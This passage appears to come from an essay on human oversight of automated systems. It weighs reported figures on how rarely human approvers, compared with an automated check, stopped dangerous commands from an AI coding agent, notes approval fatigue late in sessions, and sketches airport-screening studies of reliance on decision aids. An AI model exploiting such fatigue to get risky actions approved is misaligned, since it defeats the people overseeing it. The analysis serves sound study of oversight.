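A test with known answers is far more informative. According to Hyrax, a software vendor whose blog repeats Anthropic's figures, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than a high approval rate is. Still, Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace. Catch rates also need to be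 compared with the share of safe commands wrongly stopped, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but users can also reject a sound plan because it isn't what they want, so the rejection rates for plans and individual requests don't measure the same thing.

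### Measuring the response to accuracy at work

None of these field studies changed a system's overall accuracy and measured how professionals responded. They provide some evidence on whether professionals reject wrong recommendations, but very little on whether they would rely less on a worse system. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately showing hotline workers wrong scores would be unethical. However, organisations often replace one version of a system with another. An airport about to install a new aid could first put it on a random half of its desks, without telling screeners which version they had, and compare the two groups' decisions.

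The airport could ask screeners for their own judgement before showing the label, to get a baseline and a switch rate for each version. Asking for only a random sample of bags would limit the delay and any effect on how screeners used the aid.

The airport would also have to find out what was in the bags that nobody searched. At the desk where the aid flagged 46 bags in 100, a screener who followed every label would find 8 threats and 38 harmless bags. The airport would record 38 false alarms and no missed threats, even though 2 of the 54 bags the aid cleared contained threats. Searching a random sample of cleared bags could correct this, but real threats are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Planted test bags are more practical, as long as screeners can't recognise them and the bags are too rare to change how carefully screeners look.
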